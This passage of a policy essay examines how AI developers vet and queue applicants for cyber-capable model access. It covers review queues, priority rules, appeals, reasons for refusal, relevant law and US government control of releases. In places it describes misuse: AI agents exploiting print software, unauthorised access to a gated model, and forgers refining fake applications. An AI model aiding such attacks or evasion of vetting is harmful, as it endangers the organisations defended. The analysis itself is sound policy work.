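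The 75-seat cap forces a bank with 200 testers to choose among them, though it doesn't affect a three-person testing firm. On Anthropic's developer console, every administrator takes up a seat, even one who never uses the model. Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* warns that an organisation over its limit loses access in every workspace assigned to the programme. A firm that added a 76th person during an emergency would therefore lock out the other 75 until it removed somebody.

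Delays do less harm because Anthropic grants a lower tier of access in the meantime. A company that wants Red Team Access can have its malware analysts working within days, and only its exploit writers have to wait. The lower tier helps the hospital's penetration tester much less.

OpenAI describes access as limited, but its Daybreak guides give no seat caps or target times for decisions. The onboarding guide gives times only for the last step, when an administrator switches on access, which takes about 10 minutes for a workspace and 15 for a programming project. Applicants therefore can't plan for the days or weeks of review before that step.

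### The dispute over expanding Mythos access

Officials can also limit the number of places. On 29 April 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to about 70 more organisations, which would have brought the total to about 120. According to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, officials feared misuse and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing the work of government users such as the National Security Agency.

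David Sacks and other officials believed Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Anthropic had signed new deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, but the extra capacity would take time to arrive. Anthropic's spokesperson replied, in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), that compute "is not a constraint" and that the company was discussing additional organisations with the government.

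The press reports contain no capacity figures from either side, so outsiders could not tell who was right. The security concern had firmer support. A small group in a private online forum had got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release, and every new organisation brings more staff and suppliers who might let somebody in. But Tangermann's *The White House Suddenly Seems Pretty Terrified of Anthropic* recounts that Sacks had also suggested Anthropic might be the industry's "boy who cried wolf". If Anthropic had exaggerated the danger, there was less reason to keep the 70 organisations out.

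About five weeks later Anthropic added roughly 150 organisations, more than twice as many as officials had opposed. Either computing power was never as short as officials believed or the shortage eased quickly. A shortage would not have justified excluding anyone for long, since Anthropic could have guaranteed the government a fixed amount of capacity and let everyone else share the rest. Fear of misuse could justify a longer exclusion, because new chips would not reduce that fear. A power company waiting for access would therefore want to know whether the delay was due to limited computing power or fear of misuse.

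### Why a review queue grows suddenly

Suppose a team can decide 50 applications a day on average. In the simplest standard model of a queue, the average time from application to decision is

W = 1 ÷ (μ − λ)

where μ is the number of cases the team can decide per day and λ is the number that arrive. Multiplying W by λ gives the average number of applications in hand.

| Arrivals per day | Share of capacity in use | Average time to a decision | Applications in hand |
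|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 90% | 0.2 days | 9 |
| 49 | 98% | 1 day | 49 |
| 49.9 | 99.8% | 10 days | 499 |
| More than 50 | Over 100% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

Between the first row and the third, arrivals rise by 11% and the wait becomes 50 times as long, because reviewers cannot save up time. If they run out of applications on a quiet day, they cannot use the spare hours to clear the backlog that forms on a later busy day. A team that receives 49.9 applications a day has room to clear only one extra case every ten days.

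The model assumes that applications arrive independently at a steady average rate, that review times vary randomly, with many short reviews and a few very long ones, and that the team works through one case at a time, in order. It also assumes that nobody gives up waiting. Its results are long-run averages. If the team's members each reviewed separate cases in parallel, each case would take longer even without a queue. If every review took the same time, applicants would wait half as long for theirs to start, but the wait would still rise steeply near full capacity.

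The assumption of steady arrivals is the least realistic, because a new model or tier attracts many applicants at once. If 60 applications a day arrived for 30 working days, the team would end up about 300 behind. If arrivals then fell to 45 a day, the team would reduce the backlog by only five a day and need another 60 working days to clear it. A rush like this may explain why Red Team reviews were late soon after Anthropic opened the tier.

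Refused applicants add to reviewers' workload when they reapply. If 45 new applications arrive each day and one decision in ten leads to a reapplication, total arrivals rise to 50 a day and the queue never stabilises. Anthropic therefore has a practical reason to help applicants submit the right evidence the first time. It also tells applicants whose reviews are late that they need not reapply or contact support, which should keep duplicate applications out of the queue.

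A little extra capacity can greatly reduce waiting times. If 49 applications arrive a day, a team that could decide 52 cases a day instead of 50 would cut the average time to a decision from a day to a third of a day. A developer should therefore plan to keep its reviewers slightly underused, even though this can look wasteful when few applications arrive.

### Who should go first?

When a queue does form, the developer has to choose an order:

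| Rule | Who gains | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | Firms with staff ready to apply on launch day | File a thin application early to hold a place |
| Priority by public importance | Power companies, hospitals, maintainers of widely used software | Exaggerate how many people depend on the applicant |
| Lottery | Small and little-known applicants | Enter several times through related companies |
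| Reserved shares | The groups named, such as small or foreign defenders | Apply through a small subsidiary or a foreign branch |
| Price | Rich companies | Pay with stolen money |

First come, first served is easy to run and leaves reviewers little room for favouritism. It works well if everyone gets an answer within two days, but if the wait is two months, a water company that heard about the programme a week late could wait behind hundreds of consultants.

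Technicians' time for fixing security flaws is also scarce, and the US government has replaced a more uniform system for allocating it with one that puts the most important flaws first. On 10 June 2026, the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), ordered federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and put off the others. Agencies must consider whether the affected system is exposed to the internet, whether attackers are known to use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it would give them. If the first three are true and the attack would give full control, agencies must fix the flaw within three days, according to *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* (Smith, 2026).

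These are factual questions that a second person can check, and a developer could write similar ones for applicants, such as whether the organisation appears in an official register of power or water companies, or how many other programs depend on the maintainer's code. Anthropic already asks critical-infrastructure operators with in-house red teams for their registry listing. But a developer would be ranking applicants rather than flaws, as CISA does, and applicants would have a reason to exaggerate if they knew that a better answer moved them up the queue. There is also no evidence yet that CISA's order works, because the 180-day period for agencies to comply doesn't end until around 7 December.

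Anthropic's Glasswing results offer some support for putting important organisations first. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. The count comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic expects the true effect to be at least five times as large. But the figure does not establish that large organisations made better use of the access, because no comparable group of small ones was given it.

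Under a strict ranking, a small-town clinic could wait forever if higher-ranked applicants kept arriving. The developer could prevent this by raising each application's priority as it ages.

A lottery makes sense for applicants who have all passed the same checks and whom reviewers cannot sensibly rank, but it encourages duplicate entries. In the 2023 US lottery for H-1B skilled-worker visas, more than half of roughly 759,000 valid entries were for people whom employers had entered more than once. US Citizenship and Immigration Services then began drawing people instead of entries, and the next year only about 47,000 of 470,000 entries were for such people. Developers already verify identities, so they could draw by person from the start. A lottery would still ignore differences in need, so a consultant with no clients might get a place ahead of a hospital under attack.

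Reserved shares can make everyone wait longer, though they are appealing because small and foreign defenders are easily overlooked. Suppose the team reserves 10 of its 50 daily decisions for small firms, which send nine applications a day, and keeps 40 for everyone else, who send 36. By the formula, small firms wait a whole day and large organisations wait a quarter of a day. In a single queue, they would all wait a fifth of a day. Splitting the queue leaves each part with less spare capacity to absorb a busy day. The developer should instead guarantee small firms a minimum share and let reviewers move to whichever queue has work. Foreign applicants may need more basic help, such as a reviewer who can read their company register, and no reserved share will help if the US government blocks their access.

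So far, developers have mostly reserved money and technical help. OpenAI offers subsidised use to critical infrastructure, non-profits and open-source maintainers, though *Apply for Daybreak access credits* promises neither model access nor a timeline. In October, Anthropic (2026) announced a Critical Infrastructure Defense Program that sends engineers to organisations protecting power, water and transport systems. It also gives eligible open-source contributors six months of its Ultra plan. This aid makes access more useful, but a free subscription does not get an application reviewed sooner.

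Charging for computing power is a reasonable way to share it, because a company that pays for more use covers the cost of the chips. Selling faster reviews would be a mistake, because a ransomware gang could afford the fee more easily than a rural hospital, and paying it would not show what either one intends.

Reviewers should probably take simple applications in the order they arrive and rank slower ones by criteria they can check, raising an application's priority the longer it waits. Where trust limits the number of places, a developer should fill those by public importance too, and can then admit more people as its monitoring improves. Even VulnCheck, a critic of Glasswing, concludes in its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) that giving defenders better models is currently more likely to help them strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first.

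### Is two weeks too slow?

VulnCheck identified 495 flaws that were first known to be exploited in the first half of 2026. Attackers had used about 23% of them on or before the day the flaw entered the public register, and another 15% within the next 31 days. The median time to known exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. But about 200 flaws were exploited within 31 days, much the same as in VulnCheck's figures for 2024 and 2025, so the fall in the median does not mean that early attacks have increased.

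The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation in the third quarter started within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). That is nearly twice the share VulnCheck found within a month. The companies presumably count different sets of flaws. VulnCheck includes old flaws that attackers have only recently started exploiting, and 55 of its 495 had been public for more than four years.

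On either count, some attacks begin before even a two-day review could finish. Two weeks is also long compared with the deadlines defenders have to meet. CISA allows three days for the worst flaws. Anthropic gives software makers seven days before it discloses a flaw that attackers are already using. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) also cuts the ordinary limit for serious flaws from 90 days to 30, starting in January 2027, because different people using AI increasingly find the same flaw. A firm that applied for Red Team Access on the day an attack began would get its answer at least a week after the seven-day limit had passed.

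For many organisations, though, repair takes far longer than a review. The credit-rating company Moody's found that exploited flaws take a median of 87 days to patch (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). If an organisation that takes 87 days had to wait for a review before starting, cutting the review from 14 days to two would shorten the total from 101 days to 89. A faster review helps most where engineers are ready to act the same day.

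One recent attack shows how little time defenders can have. On 31 August, someone used a few hundred AI agents to attack print-management software used by schools and offices. According to *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), the agents wrote exploits for two flaws made public four days earlier and broke into the first victim in under four hours. The next morning they got into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. The security company GreyNoise eventually counted 395 victims in 48 countries, half of them schools. The agents ran on a cheap open-weight model, so the attacker did not have to apply for access. Most of the schools probably needed to install a fix or disconnect the server, and faster vetting would not have done either for them.

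### An urgent route for live incidents

It is best to approve a hospital before anyone attacks it, because once it has Defense Access, an administrator can add staff without a new application. This doesn't help organisations that never applied or the outside specialists they call in, who need a separate approval for client work. That approval takes about a week, and neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's programme rules set out an urgent route for these organisations or specialists.

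Reviewing urgent cases first would delay other applicants only slightly if few cases were urgent. If the team that can decide 50 cases a day receives 49, five of them urgent, and reviewers drop other work to handle those five, the average time for an urgent case falls from a day to about a fiftieth of a day, while the average for other cases rises to 1.1 days. But if 40 of the 49 applicants claim urgency, the other nine wait five days on average. The developer therefore has to check claims afterwards and withdraw access to the urgent queue from anyone who made a false one.

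Criminals also use false emergencies to hurry people past their checks. A caller who says patients will die unless the model helps within the hour may be defending a hospital or attacking one. The urgent route should therefore offer fewer capabilities and keep the essential checks. A reviewer could find the hospital's phone number independently, call to confirm the incident, and grant the hospital Defense Access for 72 hours, limited to its own systems. If the hospital needed an exploit, a firm already approved for client work could write it.

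Same-day decisions seem possible. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, van de Meer (2026) describes completing the process as an individual on the day Anthropic's safeguards interrupted a coding session. But this was one person's experience on one day in September, before the October revision, and it doesn't show how reviewers would cope with a widespread attack.

Access also has to follow quickly once an application is approved. Cloud customers get Mythos only some days later, so a hospital that uses a cloud provider could pass an hour-long review and still wait a week. The developer would need to give the hospital a temporary direct account or start it on an Opus model with fewer blocks.

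## What should an applicant be able to do after a refusal or removal?

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes a way to appeal against a refusal from its cyber programme. Refused applicants and users who have lost access can sometimes reapply, but neither company promises to check whether its first decision was a mistake.

### The rules in December 2026

Under Anthropic's October rules, refused applicants can reapply after seven days and keep any lower tier they have been granted. Anthropic suggests first checking for simple errors, such as applying from the wrong account or verifying as an individual instead of a business. Applicants can also download a PDF of their application, which will help them decide what to change.

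If the identity check fails, Anthropic allows several attempts and then offers a help form, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. Anthropic's staff can open the records that Persona holds, for example to review an appeal. An applicant with a blurry passport photo can therefore have a person review the problem, but there is no published way for a firm to do the same if a reviewer misjudged its evidence.

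Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and it does not promise to show the user that activity.

OpenAI lets an applicant who fails verification try again if the website offers another attempt. OpenAI says that if the account remains ineligible, its support staff cannot override the decision, grant access or "provide details about the checks behind the result".

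OpenAI was stricter in July. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a security researcher complained that Persona had accepted their identity but OpenAI had not approved them. A support employee replied that verification "does not support retries or appeals". The researcher had already tried four or five times, following the website's instructions to retry. A colleague on the same team was approved after a few tries on different devices.

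Others have received the same circular instructions. In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a customer paying £90 a month described being directed to support by an error message, while support staff said they could do nothing. Like the earlier anecdotes, these threads don't show how often verification fails. Persona's approval also confirms only a person's identity, so OpenAI may have had another reason to refuse.

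Both companies offer appeals to people whose whole accounts they close. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* describes a form for banned users and a "Request a review" button for organisations that Anthropic has put on hold. OpenAI has a similar form for deactivated accounts, but no published way to appeal against a refusal from Daybreak.

### Different remedies for different mistakes

| Remedy | What it can put right | What it cannot put right |
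|---|---|---|
| Reapplication | Missing or outdated evidence, or the wrong account | A mistake that the developer would make again |
| Technical correction: staff repair a record or a faulty check | A lost approval or an ID card that the software cannot read | A reviewer's judgement |
| False-block report: staff examine one blocked request | A filter that stops legitimate work | A refused application |
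| Appeal | Misread evidence or wrongly applied criteria | A bad rule that also binds the second reviewer |

Suppose Anthropic turns down the three-person testing firm because the reviewer mistook its two certified testers, sisters with the same surname and initial, for one person. The firm could reapply, but without knowing the reason it might spend the week improving its website instead of addressing the mistake. On appeal, a second reviewer could compare the two certificate numbers and reverse the refusal.

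An appeal would not help someone whose documents the identity-check software cannot read. One forum user, a Russian citizen who has lived in Estonia since birth, bought a €94 security key to qualify for Daybreak. The check then repeatedly failed to read photographs of the user's Estonian residence card. This person needs a technician to fix the check or an employee who can accept another document.

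False-block reports are for people who already have access. In its September approval email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), Anthropic directed participants to a form and said staff would review the specific block. OpenAI's support team also takes such reports, but asks users not to send exploit targets or confidential data unless the team requests them. The hospital's tester would therefore have to explain the job without naming the hospital, which makes it harder to show that the hospital agreed to the test.

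How much reapplying helps a legitimate applicant depends on why the developer refused them. In the earlier screening example, the developer refused 499 legitimate applicants. If those refusals were bad luck, for example because the reviewer was tired, a second application would have the usual 95% chance for a legitimate applicant, and about 474 of the 499 would get in. If they all came from a rule that people without certificates cannot meet, none of the 499 would get in by reapplying.

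### What an appeal would do to the screening example

Suppose all 515 refused applicants appeal, and the second reviewer reverses 70% of the wrong refusals and 10% of the right ones. These rates are invented, like the original figures.

| | Malicious | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Refused at first | 16 | 499 |
| Restored on appeal | 1.6 | 349 |
| Still refused | 14.4 | 150 |

About 218 legitimate applicants gain access on appeal for each malicious one. The appeal is therefore worth having if an attacker does less than 218 times as much harm as a defender does good. At the earlier ratio of 100 units of harm per attacker to 1 unit of benefit per defender, it adds 349 units of benefit and 160 of harm.

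A second appeal at the same rates would restore another 105 legitimate applicants and 1.4 malicious ones. That would add 105 units of benefit but 144 of harm, because the first appeal already restored many of the legitimate applicants. A developer with this ratio should allow one appeal and then require new evidence.

The result also depends on who appeals. If every attacker appeals but only a fifth of legitimate applicants do, the reviewer restores 70 defenders and 1.6 attackers, and the harm outweighs the benefit. A long form could have this effect, since an attacker with a plan may be more patient than a volunteer who maintains software in the evenings.

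To overturn a decision at the highest tiers, where one misuse could be catastrophic, the second reviewer would need much better evidence than the first reviewer had, not just a different opinion.

Appeals also take up reviewers' time. The 515 appeals would add about 5% to the original 10,000 cases. The same increase would raise the earlier team's load from 49 cases a day to about 51.5. Since that team can decide only 50 a day, its queue would grow without limit. The developer would have to hire more people for appeals, or honest newcomers would wait longer.

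### Should a refused applicant learn why?

An honest applicant can use a stated reason to decide whether to correct something, ask for a lower tier or give up. Writing the reason down also makes the reviewer more careful. A reviewer who has to write "only one certified tester" is likely to check the certificates again.

When applicants aren't told why they were refused, they guess, and honest applicants can end up fixing the wrong thing. One user on OpenAI's forum said that OpenAI automatically refuses new accounts, and the researcher with the successful colleague blamed an earlier application through the organisation route. OpenAI confirmed neither theory.

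The strongest argument against giving reasons for a refusal is that forgers can use them to improve their next application. Suppose a gang invents a testing firm and supplies a false client reference. If Anthropic explains that the client's telephone number did not match the one on the client's website, the gang will build a matching website. Because applicants can reapply after seven days, the gang could test about 52 versions in a year. Without an explanation, it would have to work out which item had failed.

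A developer can also argue that, as a private company, it may choose its customers. Several of the forum users cancelled their OpenAI subscriptions and moved to Claude after Anthropic approved them, so a wrongly refused applicant can sometimes get access from a rival. But few companies offer models this capable, and an applicant refused by both OpenAI and Anthropic may be left with a weaker open-weight model.

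Much of the danger of giving reasons depends on how specific they are. A developer could choose from a short list of categories:

| Reason given | What an honest applicant could do | What a forger would learn |
|---|---|---|
| A required document is missing or unreadable | Send it again | Almost nothing, if the developer publishes its requirements |
| The business is less than a year old | Wait | Nothing, because Anthropic already publishes this rule |
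| The work does not need this tier | Ask for a lower one, or explain the need | To describe the work differently |
| The developer could not confirm the organisation | Offer another contact or a video call | That something failed, but not which check |
| The developer has a security concern | Ask for a review | That the developer is suspicious |

The last category would frustrate an honest applicant because it gives them so little to respond to. Security clearance applicants get at least a summary of withheld evidence, and a developer could often give a similar summary, such as "the concern is about a past employer".

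OpenAI already gives reasons of this kind for some removals. On 7 July it told one user that their access had ended only because they no longer had an eligible paid plan, so they knew what to fix. US law also requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the specific main reasons, even though some applicants are fraudsters. But a lender that approves a fraudster mostly loses its own money, whereas the victims of a hacking tool are other people. The comparison is therefore a stronger argument for explaining refusals of Defense Access than for explaining refusals of access to capabilities for attacking power grids.

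No published study seems to have measured how much explaining a refusal helps a forger reapply successfully. A developer could test this by hiring people to submit false applications, giving reasons to half of those it refuses, and comparing how many in each half succeed on their second attempt.

### A fresh reviewer, a deadline and published figures

The second reviewer should not be the person who made the first decision, and ideally should not see that decision until they have reached their own view. A refused exporter's appeal stays within the agency that refused the licence, and a developer's internal appeal would have the same weakness. An internal reviewer can still catch the mistake about the two sisters, but is less likely to admit that the company's rule is unreasonable.

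A developer could also slip a random sample of decided cases, both approvals and refusals, back into its reviewers' ordinary work. If second reviewers approved 30 of 100 applicants whom the first reviewers had refused, the developer would know that its decisions depended heavily on who made them. The sample would include people who never appealed and could catch wrong approvals too, but it would miss mistakes that every reviewer makes.

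Appeals also need a deadline. Anthropic warns people appealing against account bans that its replies are slower than usual after a recent launch, but does not say how long they take. For appeals against programme refusals, it could use the same time targets as for first decisions. If it missed a deadline, it could pass the case to a more senior reviewer rather than grant access automatically, and publish how often it missed deadlines.

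The companies' account bans offer a first idea of what published figures would look like. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) and an earlier edition of the same figures from Anthropic give these totals:

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans reversed | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3.3% | 10.6% |

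The success rate more than tripled, but it is unclear whether this is good news. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become more willing to correct them. The figures are also weak evidence about wrong refusals in the Cyber Verification Program. Many of the banned accounts may have belonged to spammers who never meant to appeal, while people who apply to the programme have usually put some effort into applying.

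Anthropic would need to publish the number of refusals, appeals and reversals, and the waiting times, for each tier. It should also publish how many users it removed for misuse after restoring their access, because without that figure a reviewer who carelessly reversed every refusal would look the fairest.

### How much process does each case need?

American courts decide how much procedure a person is owed using a method from the 1976 Supreme Court case *Mathews v. Eldridge*. George Eldridge was receiving disability benefits when a state agency concluded that he had recovered. The agency told him its tentative view and reasons, let him reply in writing, and then stopped the payments. He could have a full hearing only afterwards. Eldridge argued that the hearing should have come first. According to FindLaw (2024), the Court ruled against him six to two.

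*Mathews v. Eldridge Test* lists the three factors that courts weigh:

- how important the person's interest is
- how likely the existing procedure is to take it away by mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would help
- the government's interest, which includes avoiding the cost and delay of more hearings

The ruling binds governments, so a refused applicant cannot use it against Anthropic or OpenAI. But a developer can ask the same questions, replacing the government's interest with its own costs and the public's safety.

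A short written review would be enough for a bug hunter refused Defense Access, because rechecking the documents would take little effort and wrongly granting access would usually do limited harm. A testing firm refused Red Team Access may lose clients, and the dispute may depend on whether the reviewer believes its account of past work, so a telephone call to a client would be worth the extra time. For access to capabilities that could be used to attack power grids, the public's interest in preventing misuse is so strong that the developer could reasonably decline to reopen a refusal without important new evidence.

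The Court thought written evidence suited Eldridge's case because the evidence was mostly doctors' reports. Certificates and company registrations are similar. But Eldridge would have received back payments if he had won, whereas a hospital security team that regains access after a month is too late to stop an attack in the second week. Developers therefore have a stronger reason to decide quickly than the benefits agency did.

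### What European and American law require

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a company to make a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects on a person only if the decision is necessary for a contract with them, they have explicitly consented, or a law allows it. If the company relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

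It is unclear whether Article 22 covers a refused Daybreak applicant. OpenAI says it reviews applications, but not whether a human reviews each one. A refusal might be significant for someone who earns a living from bug bounties, but probably not for a hobbyist. If Article 22 does apply, someone at OpenAI must be able to change the result, so a support team that cannot do so is not enough. The right belongs to individuals, so the three-person firm could not use it to contest being refused, though the employee who took the selfie might be able to contest a failed automated identity check.

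The GDPR also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions. A mobile-phone company turned down an Austrian customer after an automated credit check, and in 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. If a company claims this would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. An AI developer could use a similar arrangement for its hidden checks. Anthropic says it is the controller of its verification data, meaning it is legally responsible for how the data is used, so a European applicant should send a request for an explanation to Anthropic, not Persona.

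The EU's Digital Services Act requires some online services to explain restrictions they impose because of users' content and to handle complaints. Anthropic says the act covers only certain features of Claude.ai. A refusal from the Cyber Verification Program probably falls outside the act, because Anthropic is deciding who is eligible, not moderating something a user posted.

European customers may have stronger rights under their contract. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* cover individual users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and allow OpenAI to restrict access on listed grounds only if it acts "reasonably and objectively". This binds OpenAI more than sole discretion would. A Daybreak Blue user in Berlin could argue that it covers the removal of Blue, but the clause on appeals mentions only accounts that OpenAI has suspended or terminated. For business use, the terms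 exclude lost profits and, as far as the law allows, limit a claim to the greater of $100 or the past 12 months' fees. A bug hunter who paid $100 a month could claim at most $1,200, however large the missed bounty. The terms also direct consumers to an EU dispute website that closed in July 2025, so anyone relying on them should check for a newer version.

In the US, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a company to send an adverse-action notice if it turns a consumer down partly because of a consumer report, such as a credit or background report. In the notice, the company must name the agency that supplied the report and explain the consumer's right to get a free copy and dispute errors. The company does not have to explain the whole decision or reverse it.

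A check that compares a selfie with a passport probably does not count as a consumer report, but that could depend on what other data the checking company supplies. The act applies more clearly to the background checks that Anthropic requires of Red Team firms. If a firm plans to dismiss a tester because of a background-check company's report, it must first give the tester a copy. The tester may therefore have more protection against a mistake by the firm than the firm has against a mistake by Anthropic.

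### Removing access that someone already has

A removal can interrupt work in progress, so the developer needs a different procedure from the one it uses for refusals. The developer also has more evidence about an existing user than about a new applicant, because it can look at how that person used the model.

If a user's prompts suggest an attack, the developer should suspend access immediately, even if an attack is far from certain. For example, if an attacker does 100 units of harm a day and an honest user does 1 unit of good, suspension is worthwhile when the chance of an attack is above about 1%. If two of every 100 flagged users are attackers, suspending all 100 prevents 200 units of harm a day and loses 98 units of benefit.

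But 98 of the 100 suspended users are honest, and keeping them out longer makes no one safer. If reviewers cleared them in one day instead of ten, the honest users would regain 882 days of use in total, and the two attackers would stay suspended. The developer should tell users at once that it has suspended their access, give a general reason and explain how to reply. Attackers learn little from the notice, since they can already see that the model has stopped helping. The developer can keep its detection methods secret and still ask the hospital's tester for proof of permission.

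Administrative removals are rarely so urgent. The user whose plan lapsed in July subscribed again, as OpenAI's email suggested, but could not pass verification with the documents OpenAI had accepted before. A reminder and a short grace period could have prevented this. OpenAI has a better reason to repeat the identity check after someone turns off Advanced Account Security, because someone else could have taken over the account in the meantime.

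OpenAI has also removed users by mistake. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, several Daybreak Blue users reported on 19 August that their access had disappeared without warning. One had been approved eight days earlier. An OpenAI employee blamed a technical issue that affected "a limited set of users", and said OpenAI had emailed them a way to verify again. Several users replied that the new check failed, and two said they were locked out after three attempts. One said support had confirmed that OpenAI was at fault but could not restore the earlier approval.

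OpenAI now says that it corrected a fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected accounts. It has apologised, saying "This was our error", but it reviews new applications from the account holders under current requirements and does not promise to restore access.

The right remedy depends on what the fault was, which OpenAI has not explained. If OpenAI had approved people without completing its checks, it had good reason to repeat them. If it had lost the record of valid approvals, it should have restored those approvals itself. When it wrongly suspended some ordinary accounts in June, it restored them and emailed their owners, and the incident was over in less than three hours, according to Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026).

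Even if a new check was necessary in August, OpenAI could have let users keep their access for a week or two while they completed it, unless their prompts caused concern. It could also have had a person review every failure. If someone passed once and then failed with the same documents, one of the two checks was probably wrong.

When a developer finds that it removed someone by mistake, it should also correct its records. A bug hunter whose file still shows a suspension for a suspected attack may face more suspicion at her next renewal, even though the reviewer cleared her. She may also have paid for a month she could not use. Refunding the lost days would cost little and would give the developer a small reason to review suspensions quickly.

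## Who should decide: the developer, the government or an independent body?

An Anthropic reviewer who played no part in the first decision still works for the company that made it. The government could decide instead, and since June 2026 the US government has had a growing say in who gets the most capable models first. A third option is an independent body that doesn't sell models or take orders from the White House.

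### What each would do well

A developer can see how each customer uses its model. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes filters that can pause an answer while a larger model reviews the conversation. A flagged request can also lead to a review of the account's other conversations. If the hospital's penetration tester attacked a bank the day after being approved, OpenAI could notice and cut off access that same day. Officials or an outside panel would first need OpenAI to send them the prompts.

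The developer also knows best how well its safeguards hold. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing time, measured on a standard AI chip, for automated attempts to break GPT-5.6's safeguards. But a developer earns money from the customers it approves, so it has a reason to be lenient with a bank that has a large contract. A volunteer who maintains open-source software brings in almost no revenue and could still cause a scandal, so the developer has little to lose by refusing.

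Governments have intelligence that developers lack. If a spy agency knows that a testing firm is a front for a ransomware gang, it can warn the developer even if the firm's certificates are all genuine. Officials can also compare models from different companies. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had completed more than 40 model evaluations by May 2026, according to The Seattle Medium. Voters can remove a government that leaves their hospitals undefended, though this helps only if they can find out what officials decided. Canadians whose hospitals are affected by a US decision cannot vote in US elections.

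An independent body could apply one standard to every developer's applicants and hear appeals without a commercial stake in the outcome. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service plays a similar role in disputes between banks and their customers. The industry funds it through fees, customers can complain for free, and its decision binds the bank if the customer accepts it. No such body seems to exist for access to AI models. An AI ombudsman would need secure access to prompts and a way to hear secret evidence, and its independence would depend on who appointed its members.

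### What the June order set up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

- ask whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model", which the director of the National Security Agency decides after classified tests of its hacking ability
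- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners
- work with the government to choose those partners, which are organisations that get the model early

Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* points out that the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a review before public release. A hospital that is not a partner could wait 30 days for the government and then for as long as the model stays with the partners, a period the order does not limit.

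The order contains no criteria for choosing partners. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), companies that want to become partners may have to disclose sensitive information and agree to ongoing collaboration with the government. The order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a power company that officials left out could not use it to demand a reason.

The executive order's section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence or clearance for new models. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* concluded that developers kept control of their release dates and that the government had no veto. But the order did not change officials' existing legal powers, and ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's newest models.

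A voluntary scheme can also miss dangerous models. In July the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps if a major developer declined to take part, if officials defined covered models too narrowly, or if the review was too short to find the risks.

### GPT-5.6 Sol goes to about 20 customers

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 openly on 26 June, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners. The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet* cites a Bloomberg report that there were 20 partners.

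Accounts differ on who chose OpenAI's partners. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, that the model would be accessible only to customers the administration had approved. Park's *The Federal Gate* quotes a memo in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". If the quotation is accurate, officials did more than receive a list of partners. None of these accounts shows whether officials ever turned a customer down.

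OpenAI complied with the process but objected to it, saying that government approval should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from defenders, businesses and foreign partners. By 8 July, twelve days after the restriction began, the administration had cleared a broad launch, according to an Axios report cited in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. That was shorter than Anthropic's two-week target for Red Team Access, but OpenAI's announcement included no way for defenders outside the group to apply.

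### Gold Eagle, and who approves the partners

On 14 July the White House launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the June order called for. It is meant to collect findings from government and industry, rank them and coordinate repairs. It could help maintainers like Daniel Stenberg of curl, who might otherwise receive reports of the same flaw from five companies.

Gold Eagle cannot order anyone to fix a flaw. At launch, the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Experts consulted for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government was promising too much, but saw some value in helping organisations decide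 what to patch first.

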